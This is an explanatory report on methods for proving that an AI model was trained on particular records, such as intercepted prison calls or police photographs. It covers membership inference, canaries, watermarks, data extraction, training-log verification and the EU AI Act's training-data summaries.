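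Suppose the losses for a certain transcript centre on 2.0 bits per token in models trained with it and on 2.6 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.1, that loss is about 20 times as likely from a model trained with the transcript as from one trained without it. An unusual surname no longer skews the result, because it raises the loss in both groups.

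### How to score a test

Two rates describe a test at a given threshold:

true positive rate = flagged used records / all used records

false positive rate = flagged unused records / all unused records

A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUC summarises the test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen record used in training looks more like training data to the test than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

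An average like this can hide whether a test identifies anyone reliably. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first could support an accusation. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) adds that a language model's training data is a tiny fraction of all possible text, so even a test with a high AUC may produce mostly false alarms.

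### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of language models with public training text and up to 12 billion weights. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. Duan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models having trained on a huge amount of text only about once, and to the heavy overlap between the texts used in training and those left out. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles left out of training also appeared in the training set.

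The tests also failed when Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the words in a text the model had trained on. The tests classified the edited text as unused, often with a stronger score than they gave texts the model had never trained on. Replacing the names in prisoners' calls can make a text search miss them, so it might make these tests miss them too.

None of the five tests used shadow models, because training many copies of a large language model costs too much. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether these tests were weak or the task itself was hard. They trained more than 4,000 models on web text and ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 shadow models for each model under test. In their most realistic experiment, they trained each model on its training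 set once, with about 20 tokens per weight.

| Weights | Training tokens (approximate) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

The AUC never reached 0.7, and it did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues see their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less computation could achieve in the same setting. The test did better on the records it ranked highest. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be training data for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were training data and 287 were not. Guessing would have found about 500.

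Two benchmarks from 2026 match used and unused texts more carefully than most earlier work. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. Because Pythia's developers fed the models text in random order, the benchmark can compare texts from before that point with texts from after it. None of its six tests scored significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

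In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, then ran 18 tests on Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. The zlib test, one of the simplest, tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. It scored 0.59 on text from the first stage of training, which uses general web pages, code and academic papers, and 0.78 on material from the middle stage, which included a curated set of maths problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, since the maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Prison calls mixed into the general text would probably be among the harder records to detect.

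Other researchers report much higher scores. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, turned records into multiple-choice questions and achieved an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o. Such a score is convincing only if the used and unused records differ in nothing but whether the model trained on them. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, fails this condition because it treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used and those from after 2023 as unused. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that looked only at which words each article contained, without querying a language model, and correctly identified 94.7% of the "used" articles at a false positive rate of 5%. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own used and unused texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

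Outsiders also often can't compute a loss for commercial models, because many return only text and not the probabilities needed. Tests that work without probabilities give the model the opening of a record and check how closely its continuations match the rest. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, found newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o harder to test than older ones. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, ask the model for one word at a time and give partial credit for words with similar meanings. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku by comparing articles about events of 2015 and 2016 with articles about events of 2025. The gap in time may have inflated their scores too.

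### Why small and repeatedly trained models leak more

A face recogniser, or a model trained only on one prison system's calls, should be easier to test than a general chatbot because it has fewer training records, so each one has more influence on the weights. Developers with little data also usually train on it many times, which lowers the model's loss on those records more than on similar ones outside the training set.

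Hayes and colleagues measured how repeating the training data affects membership inference on a language model with 140 million weights. The AUC was 0.573 after one pass through about 7 million texts and 0.797 after ten. In another experiment, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC was 0.620 for a model trained once on the full dataset and 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the test sometimes identified fewer training records after extra passes. Repetition may therefore help more with testing whether a developer used a whole collection than with showing that it used one particular record.

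Developers commonly train face recognisers on the same photographs many times, which should make the models leak in the same way. Rezaei and Liu suggest in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that tests on such models may detect a person better than a particular photograph, although they did not measure this. Detecting the person might be enough for a family looking for a missing son.

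Good engineering makes membership inference less effective, even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) applied the likelihood-ratio test to models they had trained with standard precautions against memorisation, such as randomly altering photographs during training. The precautions made the test much weaker and the models more accurate. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened the test further.

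### What a flag means

Suppose a test catches 5% of used records and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones. An exile group runs it on 10,000 transcripts from many sources, and the developer in fact used 1 in 100 of them. The test flags 5 of the 100 used transcripts and 99 of the 9,900 unused ones. Only 5 of the 104 flags are right, so a flagged transcript has about a 5% chance of having been in the training set. In general,

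P(used | flagged) = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and π is the share of the tested records that the developer used. If the developer had used half the transcripts, 83% of the flags would be right.

Researchers usually evaluate these tests on equal numbers of records that were and weren't used in training, which makes the tests look more reliable than they would be in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez found that with a realistic threshold, and with training records making up 10% or less of the total, the share of flagged records that had been used in training often fell substantially from nearly 100%. When they retrained the model with different random choices, the test flagged a very different set of records.

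Suppose that all 10,000 transcripts come from one police archive, and that the developer used either all of them or none. The group should expect about 100 flags if the developer used none and about 500 if it used all of them. If the transcripts are independent, the standard deviation around 100 is only about 10, so chance could not plausibly produce 500. A test that reveals very little about one transcript could therefore show whether the developer used the archive. Even if the developer had used only a tenth of the archive, the expected number of flags would be 140, four standard deviations above 100.

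All of this depends on the 1% false positive rate, which the group probably measured on ordinary text. The archive contains phone calls in a single dialect, which share greetings, place names and perhaps a recorded announcement, so they might be unusually easy for a model to predict. If the false positive rate for these calls is actually 5%, the test would flag the same 500 transcripts even if the model never trained on any of them. With 100,000 transcripts, the group would get 5,000 flags and be even more certain of the mistaken conclusion.

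Rezaei and Liu found errors of this kind in image models. The false positive rate for unused images that closely resembled used ones was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. They point out that DNA analysts already account for a person's population when they calculate the chance of a random match, because genetic variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Similarly, someone testing a model on a minority's calls needs a false positive rate for that minority's speech.

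The 5% true positive rate is also optimistic for a large language model trained once on its data. Wang and colleagues ran each of their six tests on five sizes of Pythia. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tests caught between 0.6% and 1.6% of the texts used in training in all but one case, about what guessing would achieve. If the exile group got close to 100 flags from such a model, that would not show that the developer hadn't used the texts.

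### Comparing the collection with unused records

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many records, as in the archive example, but compares them with signals from similar records that the model was not trained on. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) proposed it for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They imagine a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, running the test with more access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

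Suppose the exile group has 2,000 disputed transcripts and, from the same archive, another 2,000 that the developer cannot have obtained. The tester computes several membership scores for each transcript, such as the loss and the zlib score, and uses half of each set to find the combination of scores that best separates disputed from unused transcripts. The tester applies that combination to the other half and uses a t-test to check whether the disputed transcripts look more like training data on average. The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets did not really differ. If the dialect alone causes 5% of transcripts to be flagged, it will do so in both sets, so it should not create a difference between them.

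Finding matching records is difficult. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that people who create data rarely set any aside for a future audit, and that even slight differences between the two sets can increase false positives. With a leaked police archive, the group may not know which files the developer obtained. It could use calls made after the model finished training, but those would mention different arrests and prices, and the slang may have changed.

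*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference* proposes generating artificial records that imitate the disputed ones, but acknowledges that the imitations may differ from real text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The tester first measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets apart by wording alone, then counts only the extra separation gained from the suspect model's scores.

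### Whether anyone can know the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better comparison records will not solve the problem. The false positive rate that matters is the chance that the test would flag the disputed data if the developer had trained on everything except that data:

FPR = Pr(test flags x | model trained on D without x)

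Here x is the disputed data and D is the full training set. To measure this rate, someone would have to train models on D without x and see how often the test flags x. Outsiders do not have D, and even with D, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

The false positive rate measured on other unused records can differ from the rate for the disputed record. Zhang and colleagues imagine a disputed record to which models that never trained on it give a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on randomness in training. Every other unused record always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 produces no false positives on the other records, but it wrongly flags the disputed record in half of the models that never trained on it.

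They also object to Maini and colleagues' suggestion of comparing published work with unpublished drafts. Suppose J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every extract from the books before training. The model would still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The drafts are not a fair comparison because publishing the book changed the rest of the training data.

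That objection is weaker for secret recordings, since people do not write web pages about an intercepted call, though it could apply to a leaked archive that newspapers have quoted at length. The problem with dialect remains, because a model may predict tapped calls well because it trained on radio broadcasts in the same dialect, and the tester cannot retrain it without the broadcasts to check.

A regulator could order the developer to retrain the model without the disputed data, which might be affordable for a small face recogniser. But a regulator that could obtain the whole training set could search it for the disputed records instead. Outsiders most need membership inference when the training set is secret or gone, but in those cases they cannot measure the test's false positive rate.

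### What aggregate tests can still offer

Zhang and colleagues ask for proof that would convince a judge, but a test can be useful without meeting that standard. The exile group could run the same test on several other models that cannot have been trained on the archive, such as models released before the police made the recordings. If the test also flags 5% of the calls for those models, the dialect is probably responsible. If it flags 1% for those models and 5% for the suspect model, dialect alone is a poor explanation. The developer could reply that its model was trained on other recordings in the dialect, but the group could then reasonably ask which ones.

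Other methods require less access to the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes one that uses only a model's written replies. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another, in which the tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed collection, then measures how much its outputs change on the rest. An unusually large change suggests that the model had already trained on the collection. This method worked on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. An exile group could use it without the developer's help if the developer sells fine-tuning, but the group would have to give the developer its transcripts. With either method, testers still need to know how the model would have behaved if it had never trained on the collection.

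*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to limit the average share of mistakes among the records it flags, rather than give a verdict on each record. With a limit of 10%, a list of 500 flagged transcripts would contain at most about 50 mistakes on average. An investigator could use such a list to decide where to look next, but a family could not use it to establish whether the developer had used one particular call.

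### How a developer can contest a finding

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a developer could deny having used a record even when a membership inference test correctly detects it. A developer can log every small batch of training examples and the resulting weights, and anyone with the data can check the log by repeating the steps. To deny using a record, the developer replaces each batch that contained it with other examples that change the weights in almost the same way. The forged log then appears to show how the developer could have trained the same model without the record.

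Kong and colleagues produced valid forged logs for at least 98.8% of the records in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a dataset of small photographs. The method failed for records unlike the rest of the training set, which limits its use in disputing claims that a model trained on coerced data. The developer of a model trained mostly on English would struggle to find other examples that changed the weights in the same way as thousands of calls in a minority dialect. Kong and colleagues also removed only one record at a time.

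Rezaei and Liu describe a simpler defence that requires no forgery. An auditor gives a judge a list of flagged records and evidence that the test has a low false positive rate. The developer responds with many records that closely resemble the flagged ones but were, everyone agrees, not in the training set, such as photographs that became available only after training ended. If the test flags many of these too, the judge has good reason to reject the auditor's claim. In a dispute over tapped calls, the developer could pay volunteers to record new conversations in the same dialect. If the test flagged the volunteers as often as the people on the tapes, the result would show only that the model predicted the dialect well.

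Rezaei and Liu conclude that investigators can use these tests to decide where to look for further evidence, but should not treat a result as they would a DNA match. A regulator might reasonably demand to see a training set if the test flagged a much larger share of an archive's calls than of comparable calls outside it. To prove that a developer used the data, Zhang and colleagues would rely instead on canaries, watermarks or long passages that the model reproduces.

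## Evidence of training that would stand up in court

Nobody can measure the false positive rate of membership inference or dataset inference on a large model without retraining it, which makes both weak evidence in court. (Retraining is affordable for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained their own tokenizers with and without a disputed dataset, but an AUC of about 0.77 is far from proof.)

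Zhang and colleagues describe ways around the problem. If the holder of some records makes a random choice before releasing them, the odds of that choice determine the error rate, whatever else the model trained on. Alternatively, an investigator can get the model to reproduce so much of a record that coincidence is implausible. A developer can also keep logs that let someone else check what the model trained on.

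### Canaries and the rank test

A canary is a random string or mark that someone plants in data before release to detect later whether a model trained on that data. Suppose a human rights archive is about to publish transcripts online. It picks one of the million possible six-digit numbers at random and hides it in the web page's code, where software that copies the page will collect it but readers will not see it. Later, the archive computes a suspect model's loss on each of the million numbers. If its own number has one of the ten lowest losses, the archive concludes that the model trained on the transcripts.

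To find the false positive rate, suppose that the model did not train on them and has no other connection to the archive's choice. The model then ranks the N numbers in some fixed order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. The archive was equally likely to pick any of the N numbers, so

false positive rate ≤ k / N

With k = 10 and N = 1,000,000, the rate is at most one in 100,000. The same limit applies to every model the developer might have trained without the number, so the archive doesn't need the training set or a retrained model. Some numbers, such as 123456, may be unusually easy for a model to predict, but the archive is unlikely to have picked one of those.

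The bound assumes that the archive chose at random, which it must be able to prove. Otherwise it could test all the numbers on the finished model and then claim to have planted whichever came first. It can rule this out by combining the number with a long password and giving a hash of the result to a third party before publication. (Without the password, anyone could find the number by hashing all million possibilities.)

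The bound also assumes that the choice is independent of the rest of the model's training. If newspapers quoted the number, the model could learn it from them. People are unlikely to repeat a meaningless hidden number, whereas they write about Harry Potter all over the web. Even so, the test shows only that the model trained on the number. The developer may have copied it from another website that had republished the archive's page.

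Even with a low false positive rate, the test may often miss use of the transcripts, because a number that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave no trace. The archive could plant more canaries, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that this can greatly increase how much a model memorises, which makes it hard to generalise from canaries to real records. A canary might therefore prove that a developer used the transcripts without showing how much of any conversation the model retains.

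Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested canaries that can be detected from a model's written output alone. Each canary consists of a cue and a reply, made of characters that most screens do not display and inserted between the words in alternate parts of a document. To test a model, the researchers gave it text containing the cue and checked whether it produced the reply. A trusted third party issues each owner a set of possible canaries. The owner picks one at random, registers the choice, and keeps the others for the ranking.

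Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, marking 40 to 60 documents in each. The test detected 96.7% of the planted marks. The models never produced the matching reply in more than 100,000 prompts with unplanted marks. But the researchers compared each planted mark with only 99 unused ones, so the rank test by itself guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 1%. An owner who wants a stronger guarantee needs a larger set of possible marks from the start.

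None of six publicly documented data-cleaning procedures removed these marks. Replacing about half the words with synonyms removed almost none, but paraphrasing with a language model removed all of them, as did translating the text into French or Russian and back. Translation might be routine for an army whose analysts do not read the language, so the marks could disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Anyone who knew about the marks could also delete the invisible characters. Removing marks lets a guilty developer go undetected but does not implicate an innocent one. Copying a known mark into unrelated text could implicate an innocent developer, and the scheme does not prevent it. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and the marks may be harder to detect if they were in a model's initial training data.

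### Watermarks

A watermark puts the random choice into the wording. A language model rephrases each document, slightly favouring "green" words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary is green. Readers should not notice the difference, but another model trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to choose green words, and someone with the key can measure this.

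In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) propose using one program to make several watermarked versions of each document, all with the same meaning but each with a different key, then publishing one and keeping the others private. If a model predicts the published versions better on average than the private ones, it has probably trained on them. To test this, they continued training a model with 1 billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens of text that included four sets of exam questions, once each. Each set made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 0.0000066 to 0.0007, while ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which also uses paraphrases as marks, reports no significant result for a model that had not trained on the marked text.

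*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard way of calculating p-values for watermarks can be misleading, because a model may happen to favour a particular key's words. The paper instead ranks the owner's key among many random keys, as in the canary test. If the owner's key comes third out of 10,000, the p-value is 3/10,000. A court should prefer this calculation because it depends on fewer assumptions about the model.

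In their experiments, detection was perfect when the model had seen a lot of marked text, up to about 8.3 million tokens or 6.3% of its training, but close to chance at the lowest exposure, about 71,000 tokens or 0.05%. Rastogi and colleagues detected a similar amount of text in a much larger training run, perhaps because they could compare it with private versions of the same documents. Both tests need the model's probabilities.

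In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for a watermark using only a suspect model's written replies. A watermark mostly affects words where several choices would fit, so they scored the 40,000 least predictable tokens out of 100,000 that the model had written. The p-value was 0.05 or lower in all twelve combinations of three fine-tuned models and four datasets. They could still detect the signal after further training on large amounts of unmarked text.

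Owners can mark images too. *HoneyImage* (2025) makes imperceptible changes to a few images that are hard for a model to classify. In *X-Mark* (2026), the owner of a medical dataset marks some images from one category. The owner then gives a suspect model marked images from other categories and checks whether the model wrongly assigns them to the first one.

### Getting the model to reproduce a record

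Data extraction, getting a model to reproduce part of its training set, does not require a planted mark. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on its error rate:

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage from a transcript, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the passage, because it is very unlikely to produce the same words by chance. Suppose the passage has 50 places where either of two words would have fitted equally well. There are then 2⁵⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁵, so an investigator who tries 10,000 prompts has about a one in 100 billion chance of getting the real version by luck. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real conversation exactly, but a long and unusual passage has so many that the exact number hardly matters. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because hardly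 any other continuation is plausible. The recorded announcement at the start of a prison call would also be much weaker evidence, since the model could have learned it elsewhere.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books. For the first Harry Potter novel, the models reproduced the following shares of the text:

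| Model | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures do not measure how often models reproduce an average text. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had extracted from another model. The companies have also released newer models since. Famous books appear on the web many times, while an intercepted call may be in a training set only once. Extraction is more likely to work on a leaked document that many websites have copied, or on a small model trained repeatedly on one archive.

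Some image models can also be made to reproduce their training data. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) describes one that produced a recognisable copy of a training photograph when given only the name of the woman in it. If a model reproduced a missing man's police photograph in the same way, his family would have strong evidence that the photograph, or a copy of it, had been in the training set.

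Courts have wanted evidence that a model reproduces the claimant's own material. Carlini notes that the judge in a case about GitHub's coding assistant was unpersuaded by a general study of memorisation, partly because it did not concern the claimants' code. Ahmed and colleagues report that judges in two American copyright cases pointed out that the claimants had not presented compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court has ruled that both the text a model reproduces and the text memorised in its weights can infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Someone whose calls a prison recorded might sue over privacy instead, but would probably still have to show that the model was trained on those calls.

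Failing to extract a record from a model does not show that the developer left it out of the training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of passages it had trained on and checked whether it could produce the next 50. Their best method recovered 50.7% of the passages, though the model had trained on all of them.

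Requiring an exact match also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that had a measured zero chance of being reproduced word for word, but an 86% chance of being reproduced with at most five small edits. Commercial services may also block passages that the underlying model could reproduce. Carlini adds that published counts are minimums. Researchers confirmed 600 memorised examples in the early model GPT-2, but they checked only 1,800 candidates by hand.

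### Proof from the developer

A developer could settle the matter by proving what it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure for doing this a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer keeps a training log, and a regulator checks it by repeating the training steps between two snapshots of the weights. The regulator can also check for overfitting, because a model temporarily overfits the examples it has just trained on. If a snapshot shows no sign of this for the examples logged just before it, the log is probably false. These checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

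Hashes make it harder to rewrite a log. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hashing the data so that a developer cannot later claim to have used something else. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that developers commit to their batches of data at the start of training, before they know how the regulator will check. Kong and colleagues' method of forging a log by replacing batches after training would then fail, because the replacements would not match the hashes.

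Repeating a whole training run costs about as much as the original, so a regulator would normally check only part of it. Suppose the regulator repeats a random 1% of the run's segments. If the developer secretly added prisoners' calls to 300 segments, the regulator would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, but only about a 10% chance if the developer added them to ten. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* warns that some attacks exploit partial checking.

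A developer can cheat without falsifying the log. It could secretly train a teacher model on prisoners' calls, distil that model into the one it sells, and log only the teacher's outputs as training data. The hashes would match, and a search for the original calls would probably find nothing. To catch this, the regulator would need the logs of every model whose outputs went into the training set. Even with complete logs, the regulator would have to search the data for the disputed records.

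### Using these methods on coerced data

People in detention or under surveillance do not make or keep the recordings of themselves, so they cannot mark them. A prisoner could read out a random phrase during a call, but monitoring software might flag it as a code, and a phrase spoken once would leave little trace in a model.

Organisations that hold or publish records could also mark them before release, as a truth commission might with secret police files or an exile group with testimony it puts online. Invisible characters suit testimony better than watermarks, which rephrase the text and so change what the witness said. Li and colleagues concede that even invisible characters may be unacceptable in official electronic documents, so the organisation should also keep an unmarked original. Li and colleagues also found that up to 50 different marks in one training set did not weaken detection.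 An archive could therefore give each recipient a differently marked copy and find out whose copy reached a developer.

These marks would detect only the use of marked copies. A developer that got the same files directly from the police would have unmarked copies, and it is too late to mark data that a developer has already taken.

Extraction is more useful for leaked files, because it works even if nobody prepared for it. But the investigator needs a copy of the record for comparison, because model output that reads like a prison call could be invented.

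Outsiders cannot test a secret model. The Israeli army has not opened its Arabic model to the public, and Securus sells its monitoring tools to prisons and jails. Even a prison that bought the software might not be able to extract training data from it, since Securus has described a tool that flags calls rather than one that writes text. The remaining evidence is the developer's own records, if a court or regulator can obtain them.

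| Method | Access needed | Steps needed beforehand | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary with a rank test | The model's probabilities | The record holder plants a random string and registers the choice | At most k/N |
| Invisible cue and reply | The model's written replies | The record holder plants a random mark and keeps unused ones for comparison | At most k/N |
| Watermark | The model's probabilities, or written replies for some fine-tuned models | The record holder releases only marked versions and keeps the key secret | Known if the tester ranks the key among random keys |
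| Extraction | The model's text or images | Someone keeps a copy of the record | Negligible for long, unusual passages |
| Training log with hashes | The log, the data and snapshots of the weights | The developer commits to the data before or during training | Depends on how closely a repeated run must match |
| Search of the dataset | The dataset, or an index or hashes of it | Someone compiles a list of disputed records | Low if people check the matches |
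| Membership or dataset inference | Usually the model's probabilities | Someone keeps copies of the records and, for dataset inference, comparable unused ones | Unknown for large models |

The best-known cases came to light without any of these methods, through admissions, leaks and scientists' own papers.

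## Laws that force developers to disclose training data

Governments can order a developer to disclose what it trained a model on, so that outsiders do not have to infer it from the model's behaviour. The most detailed such rule is Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, even for free, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content.

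The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may omit information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

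### What the template requires

Developers must fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and requires more detail about some sources than others.

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest |
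| Datasets licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise the type of media, the nature of the content and the languages |
| Web pages the developer scraped | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
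| Users of the developer's products | Whether it trained on their data, which products the data came from, and the type of media |
| Output of other AI models | The names of any models on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else | A description in the developer's own words |

The summary must also give the total amount of each type of media, but only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own version of the form, wanted precise figures for size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office watered down much of the detail.

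### Reading a summary for signs of coercion

No disclosure field covers whether the people in the data consented, who collected it from them, or whether they could have refused, so an investigator has to look for indirect clues.

The section on user data is the most promising. Suppose a prison telephone company trained a general-purpose model on its recorded calls and sold the model in Europe. It would have to disclose that it trained on data from its telephone service and that the data was audio. One of the Commission's examples of audio content is "private audio communication". An investigator could learn almost everything from a summary with those three details. But the section excludes customers' data that a developer uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. If a prison sent its recordings to a software company for such fine-tuning, the company could leave them out of its summary.

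The sections on private data reveal much less. Suppose a broker privately sells the hypothetical police dataset of 40,000 photographs to a developer. If the dataset is not publicly known, the developer could describe it as "images containing personal data" without naming the broker or the police.

The developer could disclose even less if it licensed the photographs directly from the police, since a police force may well own the rights to photographs its officers take. For licensed data, the developer only has to tick "yes" and "image". The Commission explains that rights holders need less information from the summary because they are parties to the agreement. That reasoning works for a newspaper that sells its own archive, but not for police photographs, where the people who need the information are those photographed, and they signed no agreement with the developer.

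A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a model trained on 5 billion public images, the developer would have to name only datasets with more than 150 million images. There are far too few police photographs to meet that threshold. If the model trained on a million public images, the photographs would make up 4%, and the developer would have to name the dataset and link to it.

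The list of scraped domains might include sites that host leaked files. A developer that crawled 20 million domains would have to list the top 10%, or two million, probably including many sites that host large leaks. A small company need only list 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so it could easily omit the same sites. The Commission recommends that developers answer requests about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest, but answering is voluntary, and the recommendation concerns works that rights holders put online themselves. Someone whose police file leaked did not put it online and usually has no copyright in it.

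The section on AI output partly closes the loophole of distilling a model trained on coerced data. If the teacher model is not on the market, the developer must describe it, including its training data in general terms if the developer knows what that data was and people need the information to exercise their rights. If the teacher is on the market, the developer must name it and link to its summary, if there is one. An investigator could follow these links from model to model, but may reach an older model whose developer has until 2027 to publish a summary.

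Developers must also describe the languages in the training data and, where practicable, its regional or demographic characteristics, which can provide another clue. A large amount of private audio in Uyghur would be a good reason to ask how it was collected. But the form focuses on the EU's official languages, so a developer might just write "and other languages".

Annex XI of the Act also requires developers to keep more detailed, confidential records of how they obtained and selected their data and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. The AI Office can ask for these records, though most developers of open-source models do not have to keep them. A regulator suspicious of some audio could therefore find out where it came from, but the people recorded could not.

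Nobody routinely checks whether a developer's summary of its training data is true. The AI Office may verify that the developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was used. It can act on complaints, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, but a complaint about a secret dataset would probably have to come from an insider.

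### What developers have published

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries of their training data, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. By August, all three had published some. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for every published summary. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39 summaries the lab found and estimated that another 20 models should have had one.

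Each summary received one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), transparency means that the information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and usefulness means that people can understand the training and act on what they learn. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, and the assessors could not compare the summaries with the training data.

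Several of AIAL's complaints are about the fields that someone investigating coerced data would need most. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages the model had trained on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find, and Maynard notes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that there is no official list of them.

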